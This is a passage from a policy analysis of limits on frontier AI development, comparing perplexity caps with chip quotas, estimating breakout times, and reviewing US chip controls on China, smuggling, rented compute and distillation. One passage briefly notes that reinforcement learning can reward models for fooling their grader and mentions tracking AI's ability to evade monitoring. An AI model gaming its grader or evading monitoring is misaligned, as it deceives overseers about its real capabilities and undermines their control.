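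### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI has proposed limiting how good pre-trained models become, instead of how much computation goes into them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. They would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for laboratories to require safeguards before each step up in intelligence, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

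A perplexity limit has an advantage over a FLOP limit because better pre-training methods do not loosen it. A developer that finds a way to reach the permitted perplexity with a tenth of the compute still may not train a model past it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes a similar point from a METR employee who was speaking personally.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called loss an excellent research tool but objected to basing a limit on it, because loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Developers can also shift loss by changing how they train or test a model. Each laboratory measures it on its own private code, so at present outsiders can compare only how fast each company's figure falls. If laboratories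 agreed to cap only pre-training, they would put more into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warned "may be a more dangerous path" (quoted in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, a 2026 article in The Rupture Brief). Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, which can include ways of fooling the grader. Kaplan would track general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

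OpenAI's own history supports the first objection. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, the loss of its models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, so almost all of its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast from April 2024. Companies shifted their effort to post-training and reasoning without a treaty because the gains there were quicker, and a limit on pre-training would give them a stronger reason to do the same.

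However, pre-training has become more important again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the pre-training loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. If the trend is real, a perplexity limit would hold developers back far more now than it would have in 2024. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of data.

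In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support a perplexity limit as one part of a wider regime. They write that a third party could fairly easily build a common test set, and that competent auditors would probably notice blatant manipulation. They worry more that existing pre-trained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build better models within the limit. They also expect companies to keep inventing pre-training methods that they are not allowed to use. This is a serious drawback between rival states, because a state outside the agreement could steal those methods and use them at once.

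### Why a chip quota reaches further

All these substitutes run on chips. A company that reaches a training cap on its main run can still buy more chips for reinforcement learning, generated data and long reasoning. Under a chip quota, it would have to take those chips from other uses. Suppose the quota freezes a company's stock of chips when half of its compute goes to research, the share Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI in 2025. The company could at most double its research compute, once, by giving up all its customers. With the same staff, that would speed up research by about 40 percent under the square-root rule.

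A quota also forces a trade-off between how long models reason and how many copies can run. If each copy of a model uses 100 times as much inference compute, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. This directly affects AI research, because a company that wants its AI researchers to think longer can run fewer of them. Ord notes that a thief who copies a model's weights still has to pay to run it, so a state short of chips would gain less from stealing a model that needs long reasoning to perform well. A quota also avoids most of the classification problem, since inspectors can count chips without deciding whether a given job is safety work or capabilities research.

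A chip quota is still an incomplete remedy. It does not stop researchers from finding better ways to do reinforcement learning on the chips they have, and nobody knows how much of Ivanov's 6.9 points a year came from better methods and how much from more compute. A quota also restricts the total amount of AI work more than the best performance on a single task. A government could use most of its permitted chips to reason about a few military or research problems and leave its other users with very little. Finally, long reasoning does not need the huge, tightly connected data centres that large pre-training runs use. If developers come to rely on it, they can spread their chips over many smaller sites, some rented abroad, and inspectors will find it harder to count them.

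## Chip stocks: how quickly a state could break out of a limit

A limit protects a state only if the state would have time to respond once its rival stopped complying. Nuclear negotiators call this margin breakout time. For AI, breakout time is how long a state that abandons a limit would need to complete a prohibited training run, and it depends mostly on how many chips that state already has.

### The calculation

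A training run of F FLOP on N chips, each performing s useful FLOP per second, takes

T = F / (N × s)

A forbidden training run of 10^27 FLOP would use about twice as much compute as Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. At the same useful speed as before, 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, one million H100-equivalents would perform 4 × 10^20 FLOP each second and finish the run in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

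| H100-equivalents in use | 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's ceiling) | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 4 years | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 145 days | 290 days |
| 1 million | 42 minutes | 14 days | 29 days |
| 10 million | 4 minutes | 35 hours | 2.9 days |

A state with a million chips could therefore undo a training compute cap within weeks of deciding to. A chip quota would lengthen that time, because halving the number of chips doubles the time a run takes. For a run of 10^27 FLOP to take at least six months, a quota would have to limit the state to about 160,000 H100-equivalents, and for it to take at least a year, about 79,000. These estimates are somewhat optimistic about how much time inspectors would have. They assume that chips run at 40 percent of an H100's 16-bit peak, which is only a fifth of the 8-bit peak that Epoch AI uses to count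 chips. A developer that trained in 8-bit arithmetic and also reached 40 percent of peak speed would halve every time in the table.

The formula also treats all the chips as one machine. Chips that train a model together have to exchange updates constantly over fast links, and Epoch AI warns that even a single data centre might not work as one training cluster. Developers have linked several campuses for one run, but so far only below the frontier. To help inspectors, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones out of it. The slow links would carry enough data to answer users but not enough to train a large model efficiently, so a state that wanted to break the agreement would first have to rewire its data centres.

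Finding power and staff adds further delay. OpenAI needed 1.9 gigawatts for its 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a government that gathers a million chips at a new site also has to find more than a gigawatt of electricity. It also needs engineers who have managed very large training runs, and after several years under a cap, few people would have done so recently.

Better training methods shorten breakout time. If efficiency improves 3.5-fold a year, then after two years a run of about 8 × 10^25 FLOP achieves what took 10^27 at the start, and a million chips can complete it in less than two and a half days. Adding chips shortens breakout time further. Epoch AI finds that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. If a state's stock kept growing at that rate while its training stayed capped, the extra chips and better methods together would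 cut its breakout time for a given capability about ninefold a year, from 29 days to three days after one year and less than nine hours after two. A quota would stop the growth in chips and probably slow the growth in efficiency.

### Present stocks

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Between 12 and 16 million of these were running, depending on how long installation takes. At the growth rate since then, the total sold would pass 50 million around the end of 2026. Google's chips alone added 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter.

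Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 percent of the computing power sold, and Chinese companies just over 5 percent. The Chinese share excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, counts both and gives a median estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About 0.9 million of these come from Chinese makers, 0.46 million from legal imports, 0.45 million from smuggling and 1.03 million from rental abroad.

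| Stock | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Five American companies, end of 2025 | about 14 million | 2 days |
| China, including chips rented abroad | 2.8 million | 10 days |
| China, chips inside the country | 1.8 million | 16 days |
| Chinese companies, Epoch AI's count | about 1 million | 29 days |
| Colossus 2 in Memphis, projected for July 2026 | 1.1 million | 26 days |
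| Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, January 2026 | 130,000 | 7 months |
| Huawei's site at Horinger, November 2026 | 81,000 | 1 year |

The national figures are lower bounds on breakout time, because no government could put every chip on one run. The single-site figures are more realistic, and they differ more between the two countries than the national stocks suggest. An American company might soon be able to do a 10^27 run at one site in under a month. A Chinese company would need most of a year at Zhangbei. At Horinger, based on Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the run would take more than about nine months, beyond which training runs stop being worthwhile. To go faster, China would have to link several sites.

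The chips rented abroad are the least useful for a breakout, since the host governments could cut off access as soon as they noticed the breakout. ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese companies can use them for large-scale training because of the delay in sending data over such long distances. A reader replied that the distance should not prevent training and that Chinese restrictions on exporting data are probably the larger obstacle. The reader also cited a government speech that put China's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP/s at the end of 2025. That is 1.6 million H100-equivalents if officials meant 16-bit arithmetic, which is close to ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside the country, or half as many if they meant 8-bit.

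### Chips a government could redirect

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Including the laboratories inside Google and Meta, the share was probably still under half. The rest served cloud customers, smaller developers, people running open-weight models, and social media recommendation systems. A government that wanted to break a cap could take chips from these other uses without taking any from its leading laboratories.

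If each government diverted a tenth of the chips its companies owned at the end of 2025, the United States would have 1.4 million chips and could finish a 10^27 FLOP training run in 21 days. China would have about 100,000 and would need 290 days. Under an equal cap on training, China would therefore rely heavily on American restraint, while the United States would have most of a year to notice if China diverted the same share of its chips. This gives China a strong reason to want a chip quota alongside any cap, and the United States a strong reason to resist one.

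The run would cost a state little. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, for a stock of chips that grew from around 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents during the year. At that price, the 29 million chip-days in a 10^27 FLOP run would cost somewhat over a billion dollars.

These chips are already in use, however. The hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30 percent in 2026, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts a shortage soon, especially for AI agents that work through long tasks. Redirecting chips would take them from paying customers, some of whom would notice. If OpenAI moved the half of its compute that serves users, about 870,000 H100-equivalents, to a secret training run, the run would reach 10^27 FLOP in 33 days, but around a billion people would lose ChatGPT during that time. Taking a little compute from each of many users would be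 much harder to spot.

Some of the stock is also badly suited to training. Chinese buyers acquired about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia designed for China with low arithmetic speed but high memory bandwidth. They count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, though ChinaTalk considers an H20 arguably better than an H100 for running finished models. A quota written in H100-equivalents would reflect how little H20s add to a breakout but understate their value for running models.

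Spare computing capacity outside the leading laboratories may shrink. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two companies start with a fifth of the world's compute, grow it a third faster than the world total grows, and hold about 80 percent within five years. A government that wanted to take over chips would then have fewer companies to persuade or compel, but it would have to interrupt the services of its most important AI developers.

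### What a small undeclared share could do

If inspectors accounted for 99 percent of 16 million running chips, they would still miss 160,000, enough for a 10^27 run in six months. Hidden chips would matter even more under a strict quota, because a state allowed 79,000 chips would cut its breakout time from a year to six months by hiding another 79,000.

Current estimates are far too imprecise to catch cheating on this scale. Epoch AI's database of large data centres, which relies on satellite images, permits and company disclosures, covered about 26 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of March 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the share at 44 percent by November. For smuggled chips in China, ChinaTalk's 90 percent range runs from 193,500 to 1.35 million H100-equivalents. One news story, about an alleged plot by executives at the server maker Supermicro, raised the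 median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. That increase of 72,000 is nearly as large as the quota that would keep a 10^27 run a year away.

Hidden chips would be harder to use than declared ones, because Nvidia would not service a large cluster of smuggled chips and a state would have to spread them out to avoid detection. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that sites with as few as 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run. Twenty such sites would hold 100,000 chips. The paper therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. That works well for chips made after monitoring starts. For the tens of millions already sold, inspectors would have to compare sellers' records with the chips they find, and those records will not show where every chip went.

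### Buying before an agreement binds

A quota that froze each state's holdings on the day it took effect would reward whoever had bought the most chips by then. MIRI expects one to two years to pass before its agreement could start, and a stock that grows 2.6-fold a year would be 2.6 to 6.8 times as large by then. States and companies have acted ahead of limits before. Chinese companies bought chips ahead of American export controls, and the Soviet Union moved tanks beyond the Urals before a 1990 treaty limited conventional forces in Europe. Basing the quota on holdings at an earlier date would remove much of the reward, if the parties could agree on what each had held.

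Chip production limits how far such a rush could go. China cannot make many chips itself. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it lacks high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip quickly. China could gain chips much faster by importing them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, three million of Nvidia's H200 chips bought in a single year would exceed what China could make itself until 2028 or 2029. That purchase would also be about three times China's whole stock at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. The United States could block those exports, so it has more control over a Chinese rush than China has over an American one. Companies worldwide were already spending close to $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres in 2026, and factories could not quickly make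 many more chips, so a sudden rush would mostly affect who gets them.

### Compute overhang

Chips bought while a cap limits training create a compute overhang, a gap between the largest training run a company could carry out and the largest the cap allows. Critics of pauses argue that this gap would produce a burst of progress when the limit ended.

Suppose a cap freezes the largest training run for three years while a developer's stock of chips grows 2.6-fold a year, or nearly 18-fold in total. When the cap ends, the developer can train with nearly 18 times as much compute by using the same share of its chips for the same number of days. The relationship that Whitfill and colleagues estimate implies that this single run would make the time horizon about 3.7 times as long. That equals roughly thirteen months of progress at the old rate of one doubling every seven months. Scale-dependent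 innovations could make the jump larger, because their benefits would arrive all at once. The developer would still have reached that level sooner without the cap. Critics have a stronger argument about preparation, since governments would have had years to prepare for a gradual rise but might get only weeks to prepare for a sudden one.

Ageing reduces the overhang slowly. Epoch AI puts a chip's typical life at three to six years. Its *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retired chips, because so many new ones arrive that the old ones hardly matter. Retirements would matter under a quota that banned new purchases. If sales had been growing 2.5-fold a year and every chip lasted exactly five years, 16 percent of the stock would be gone after three years, 40 percent after four and all of it after five. The loss comes late because most chips are new when the ban begins. MIRI's optional production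 ceiling allows for replacements, so ageing would not reduce the stock.

A better reply to the overhang argument is probably that companies would use their chips for inference. Companies barred from training larger models have little reason to pay for hardware designed for training, and hardware is already becoming better at serving users. Epoch AI finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. A cap on training would probably strengthen that trend. When the cap ended, a company would have to divert chips from serving customers to train a larger model, and some of those chips would lack the fast links that training needs. This reply is much weaker for a government that sees the race as a matter of survival and is willing to inconvenience those customers.

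### Exit terms and the incentive to stockpile

The way a limit ends affects how many chips a state wants to hold at that point. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies this question for a training compute cap like MIRI's, signed by China and the members of NATO. He reviews eight treaties and finds that none sets criteria for declaring its purpose achieved and ending the treaty. They mostly specify how a dissatisfied state may leave.

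Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. These would cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it terminate. He expects the cap to rise in steps once they agree. A state could also withdraw after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice.

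Finke proposes a four-month notice period for withdrawal because a state outside the agreement might obtain enough chips for a training run at the limit and start to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier facility so far took about four months, so members could give notice and still leave in time to stay ahead. Four months is fairly short by historical standards, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements in a study he cites. If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

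Under a training compute cap alone, these terms would probably increase stockpiling. A state with a million spare chips could give notice, spend four months preparing its data and network, and complete a 10^27 run 29 days after the notice expired. A rival that had bought no chips would have to build a facility within the same four months, but the fastest planned schedule for a gigawatt-scale site is twelve months. Each government would therefore want a reserve of chips in case the other left, even if neither intended to leave first. A longer notice period would give the rival time to build, but it would also delay members' response to an outsider, giving them another reason to keep chips ready.

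The fixed term has a similar effect. Finke notes that developers who expected the agreement to lapse could use its last years to prepare, and that the limits might have to cover such preparation, which would make them harder to enforce. A chip bought in the fourth year would still be nearly new when the agreement ended after the fifth. A state that had prepared could also refuse an extension, since extending the limits requires agreement. Hoarding would be riskier if the limits ended when safety research met certain conditions instead of on a fixed date, because the chips might wear out first. However, companies with large stocks of chips would then have a strong incentive to persuade governments that the conditions had been met.

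Finke's stepwise increases would reduce the burst at the end, because a threefold rise in the cap lets a developer use only part of its overhang. But a state that withdrew could skip the remaining steps. Adding a chip quota changes the incentives more than any of these exit terms. If two states each held 79,000 H100-equivalents and one gave notice, neither could finish a 10^27 run in less than a year without acquiring more chips. If the quota stayed in force until the notice expired, both would also start buying on the same day. The state that could obtain and install new chips faster, currently the United States, would then have the advantage.

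## The record of US chip controls on China, 2022 to 2026

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, including many that foreign factories make with American technology. No state has yet been subject to an agreed chip quota, so these export controls are the nearest thing to a real test of limiting a rival's chips. China has far fewer chips than the United States, yet its best models are only months behind, and people who study the controls disagree about what that means.

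### A control that kept changing

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has changed its policy on AI chips almost every year. The main dates are in Epoch AI's study of chip smuggling, *Diversion and resale* (2026), and the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

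| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips and on equipment for making them |
| October 2023 | New performance thresholds and wider scope |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing plan, which the next administration said in May it would not enforce |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement that stopped sales of the H20, Nvidia's chip for China |
| July 2025 | United States lifts the H20 restriction; China then restricts H20 imports itself |
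| December 2025 to January 2026 | United States allows sales of the more powerful H200, case by case |
| November 2026 | Licence requirement for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies |

Loosening the controls did not reliably bring chips into China. The January 2026 rule could have allowed exports of up to a million chips, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so a million of them would have increased the stock inside China by more than half. The American government attached conditions, including tests by an outside laboratory and a cap of half the number sold to American customers. Beijing approved 400,000 chips for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and considered requiring buyers to take a quota of domestic chips with every order. ETO's *Acceleration or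 Autonomy?* reports that the companies had not placed orders under those approvals by early 2026. In August, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) still described deliveries as highly uncertain. By November, Nvidia was "no longer shipping" the H200, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

The November 2026 rule addressed the largest legal way around the controls. Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in foreign data centres, because American law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. In August, BIS was mapping this trade after Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, drew attention to it (Stanciuc, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, 2026). BIS acted three months later, amid a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore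 cloud company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre only if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Compute is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 in both 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, so this unit avoids one of the ambiguities in counting H100-equivalents. The threshold is about 760 H100s, which would need 38 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's proposed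 ceiling, and more than a century to perform 10^27. The rule therefore allows a good deal of research but not frontier training, as long as BIS notices when a customer combines several small sites. This is why the rule counts linked data centres as one.

Operators that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS also now requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which present, in the rule's words, "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (quoted in ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that a Chinese company may still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

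### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates of China's lag come from different sources and use different measures, so they indicate its size better than its trend. MIRI's drafters put it at around six months in November 2025. In May 2026 Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper calling for tighter controls, put American models at least several months ahead. In October DeepSeek's own researchers estimated a lag of roughly three to six months, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

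None of these figures suggests that the lag has grown, which is odd if chips matter as much as the square-root rule implies. If a leading American laboratory does research about 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart, as Parrack estimates, the Chinese laboratory would make about six months' worth of American progress each year, and its lag would grow by nearly six months a year. Either the rule exaggerates the value of extra chips, or Chinese companies have made up the difference by copying American work. A steady lag also means that Chinese models have been improving as fast as American ones, even while the frontier was speeding up.

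DeepSeek gave critics of the controls their best-known example. The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* cites DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, released in late 2024 and early 2025, as showing that Chinese companies could build advanced models despite the controls. V3 used about a seventh of GPT-4's training compute, but it came out 21 months later. Efficiency was rising threefold a year, so by then any competent developer would have needed only about a seventh of the compute to match GPT-4. V3 was better than GPT-4, which put DeepSeek somewhat ahead of that trend, but the trend explains most of the drop in compute that surprised people.

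DeepSeek also had good hardware. It trained V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Nvidia could sell H800s to China until the October 2023 rule. V3 is therefore much better evidence of what a skilled company can do under a loose control than of what it could do without American chips. Anthropic cites government and media reports that DeepSeek trained a later model on chips the United States had banned from sale to China.

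The most direct reports of delay date from November 2026. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said everyone in China now had less advanced compute, and training of Tencent's next models would probably be delayed. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a three-trillion-parameter model, that month. The News International reports that the release may slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later, and that Z.AI released a model a quarter of the size in the meantime. Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly for a year and to regain its earlier pace in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

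These reports are weaker evidence than they appear. Nearly all came within two weeks of a rule that gave existing services until February, so the companies were mostly reacting to compute they expected to lose. Z.AI's trouble had started earlier, when OpenAI and Anthropic began blocking attempts to copy their models. A company with a late model also has a reason to blame the US government. Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in the same week as the rule, and its quarterly capital spending had risen 60 percent over the year to $7.6 billion. If the lag widens during 2027, after the 90 days have passed, that will be much better evidence than what companies said in November.

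### Stockpiles and smuggling

Chinese companies have repeatedly bought chips while the rules still allowed it. Epoch AI estimates that they imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the ban in April 2025, at over $80,000 per H100-equivalent. The servers in the largest smuggling case cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent at the manufacturer's price, and black-market buyers typically pay one and a half to two times that price. H20 buyers were paying for memory bandwidth more than for arithmetic, so the control pushed China's legal purchases away from chips suited to training, though it barely reduced the money spent.

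Stockpiles also delay the effect of a control. IFP notes that developers have kept using older generations of chips for frontier training for roughly four years, so a chip that reached China just before the October 2023 rule could still be training models in 2027. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, stockpiled foreign parts as well. Epoch AI estimates that about 430,000 of the 1.5 million AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 will use leftover Samsung memory or memory smuggled in 2025, and that the stockpile will then be gone.

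Smuggling grew as the rules tightened. Epoch AI estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents (90 percent range: 290,000 to 1.6 million) had entered China illegally by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the computing power in the country. The estimated number smuggled per year tripled from 159,000 in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because the H20 ban increased demand.

Epoch AI produced this estimate using two methods. The first added up the chips in cases reported in indictments and press investigations, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, the alleged scheme by Supermicro employees (about 141,000) and Megaspeed (about 111,000), account for nearly nine tenths of that total. Epoch AI then allowed for undetected smuggling by assuming that investigators find between 10 and 80 percent of the chips. The second method multiplied the number of black-market dealers in China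 by the volume each one handles. The methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000 respectively. Their agreement is reassuring but not decisive, because both depend heavily on guesses about unobserved smuggling, and some of the same chips may appear in both sets of evidence.

Nanos and colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis think the total is higher. Their data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China. That is about 1.3 million H100-equivalents if the chips use power as efficiently as OpenAI's did at the end of 2025. Part of their evidence comes from public trade records. By value, China records importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan as Taiwan records exporting to China. Some of the difference arises because China lists the country where goods were made, while Taiwan lists the country it ships them to. But the servers arriving through Malaysia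 and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which is in the price range of AI servers, not ordinary ones. The trade category also includes unrestricted machines, so the figures show a large flow but don't give an exact count.

Black-market prices give some idea of how much a leaky control slows research. After Beijing discouraged purchases of the H200, an illicit server with eight of them sold for about $330,000, which Tom's Hardware describes as a 50 percent premium over Nvidia's price for China. At that price, a company with a fixed budget would get a third fewer chips. By the square-root rule, its research would run at about 82 percent of the speed possible at Nvidia's price. This probably understates the harm, because supplies were also unreliable. However, the premium partly reflects Chinese customs checks rather than American ones.

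### Rented chips

Renting gave Chinese companies legal access to chips they could not import. King (2026) estimated in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting even a modest share of the American cloud could be adding over 60 percent to China's AI compute. ChinaTalk's estimate is similar, at about a million rented H100-equivalents against 1.8 million inside the country. The trade was growing quickly until November. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports a forecast in the South China Morning Post that Chinese companies would rent the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s by the end of 2027. IFP forecast that remote access would make up about a third of China's AI compute by then. If both were right, China would have had access to more than 8 million H100-equivalents in total.

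Later evidence suggests that distant rented chips are useful for large training runs, which ChinaTalk had doubted. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. Tencent's warning about its training schedules also makes little sense unless it was doing some of its training on rented chips.

This rented supply was much easier to cut than smuggling because it depends on large buildings with known owners. Soon after the rule appeared, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. According to Nanos and colleagues, data-centre operators with Chinese tenants have been trying to sell their chips, and banks have suspended loans for such projects. Some suppliers went further than the rule required. ChinaTalk's figures imply that losing everything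 they rent would cut Chinese companies' available compute by more than a third, though BIS may license some of the rentals.

### Chinese chips

TrendForce expects domestic products to take nearly 90 percent of China's market for high-end AI chips in 2026, but that market is small, and the US and Chinese governments have largely excluded Nvidia from it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips will amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, while Nvidia's 5.9 million will amount to 23 million. On these figures, Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has about a seventh of the computing power of an Nvidia chip.

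Controls on parts and equipment explain much of the difference. Huawei's main shortage is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which China's memory makers are only beginning to produce. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. American restrictions on lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, keep China's best factory at about half the transistor density that Nvidia gets from TSMC in Taiwan. As the memory shortage eases, the weakness of each chip becomes the larger problem. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times China's domestic HBM supply in 2028 would raise that to only about 11 percent.

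Huawei partly compensates by connecting more chips. One of its systems links 384, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese chips are also more competitive for running models than for training them. They can therefore serve customers and free Nvidia chips for research. A quota that counted every chip by its arithmetic speed would not fully account for that benefit.

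### Copying models instead of buying chips

Distillation lets a company benefit from the compute another developer used for long training runs and failed experiments. The company sends that developer's stronger model a large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model on them. The practice is common within companies and is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

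In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). That month, Anthropic disclosed that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected campaigns involving Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. If the exchanges averaged a thousand tokens each, they would contain about 200 billion tokens, just over 1 percent of the text that Meta used to train Llama 3.1. That would be far too little to pre-train a large model, but it is a lot for post-training, where a small number of good examples can teach a skill.

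Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Developers everywhere do use it, but the American complaint is about fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service, which that defence doesn't address. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

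The only figure for the effect of distillation comes from DeepSeek's researchers, who reportedly estimated in October that their lag could grow to nine months if they lost all access to the models they distil from. That would mean distillation shortens the lag by three to six months. On Parrack's numbers, a Chinese laboratory should fall behind by about that much in a single year, so distillation could plausibly explain why the lag has stayed short. But the estimate is an untested internal guess, reported second-hand, and a company that distils less might put more effort into its own methods.

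Distillation also depends partly on chips. Anthropic argues that a company needs a minimum amount of compute to learn from another's model at all, so tighter chip controls would make distillation less useful. A laboratory with few chips can collect many answers from another's model but still be unable to train a large model on them.

### How large the compute gap is

Published estimates of the American advantage in compute range from about fivefold to almost fiftyfold, mainly because analysts count different things.

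| Comparison | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute produced in 2026, with no exports to China | 21 to 49 | IFP |
| Nvidia's output against Huawei's, 2026 | about 26 | Epoch AI |
| Chips owned by five American companies against chips owned by Chinese ones, end of 2025 | about 14 | Epoch AI |
| American against Chinese AI compute, October 2026 | 9 | Parrack |
| The same five companies against chips inside China, end of 2025 | about 8 | Epoch AI, ChinaTalk |
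| The same five companies against all compute available to China, end of 2025 | about 5 | Epoch AI, ChinaTalk |

The ratio of US to Chinese compute is highest when it counts only new production, because that excludes China's older imports. This ratio is also the most sensitive to policy. IFP estimates that unrestricted H200 sales would have cut the American advantage in compute produced in 2026 to between 1.2 and 6.7 times China's. Ratios based on existing stock change more slowly, and they fall sharply when smuggled and rented chips are counted as China's.

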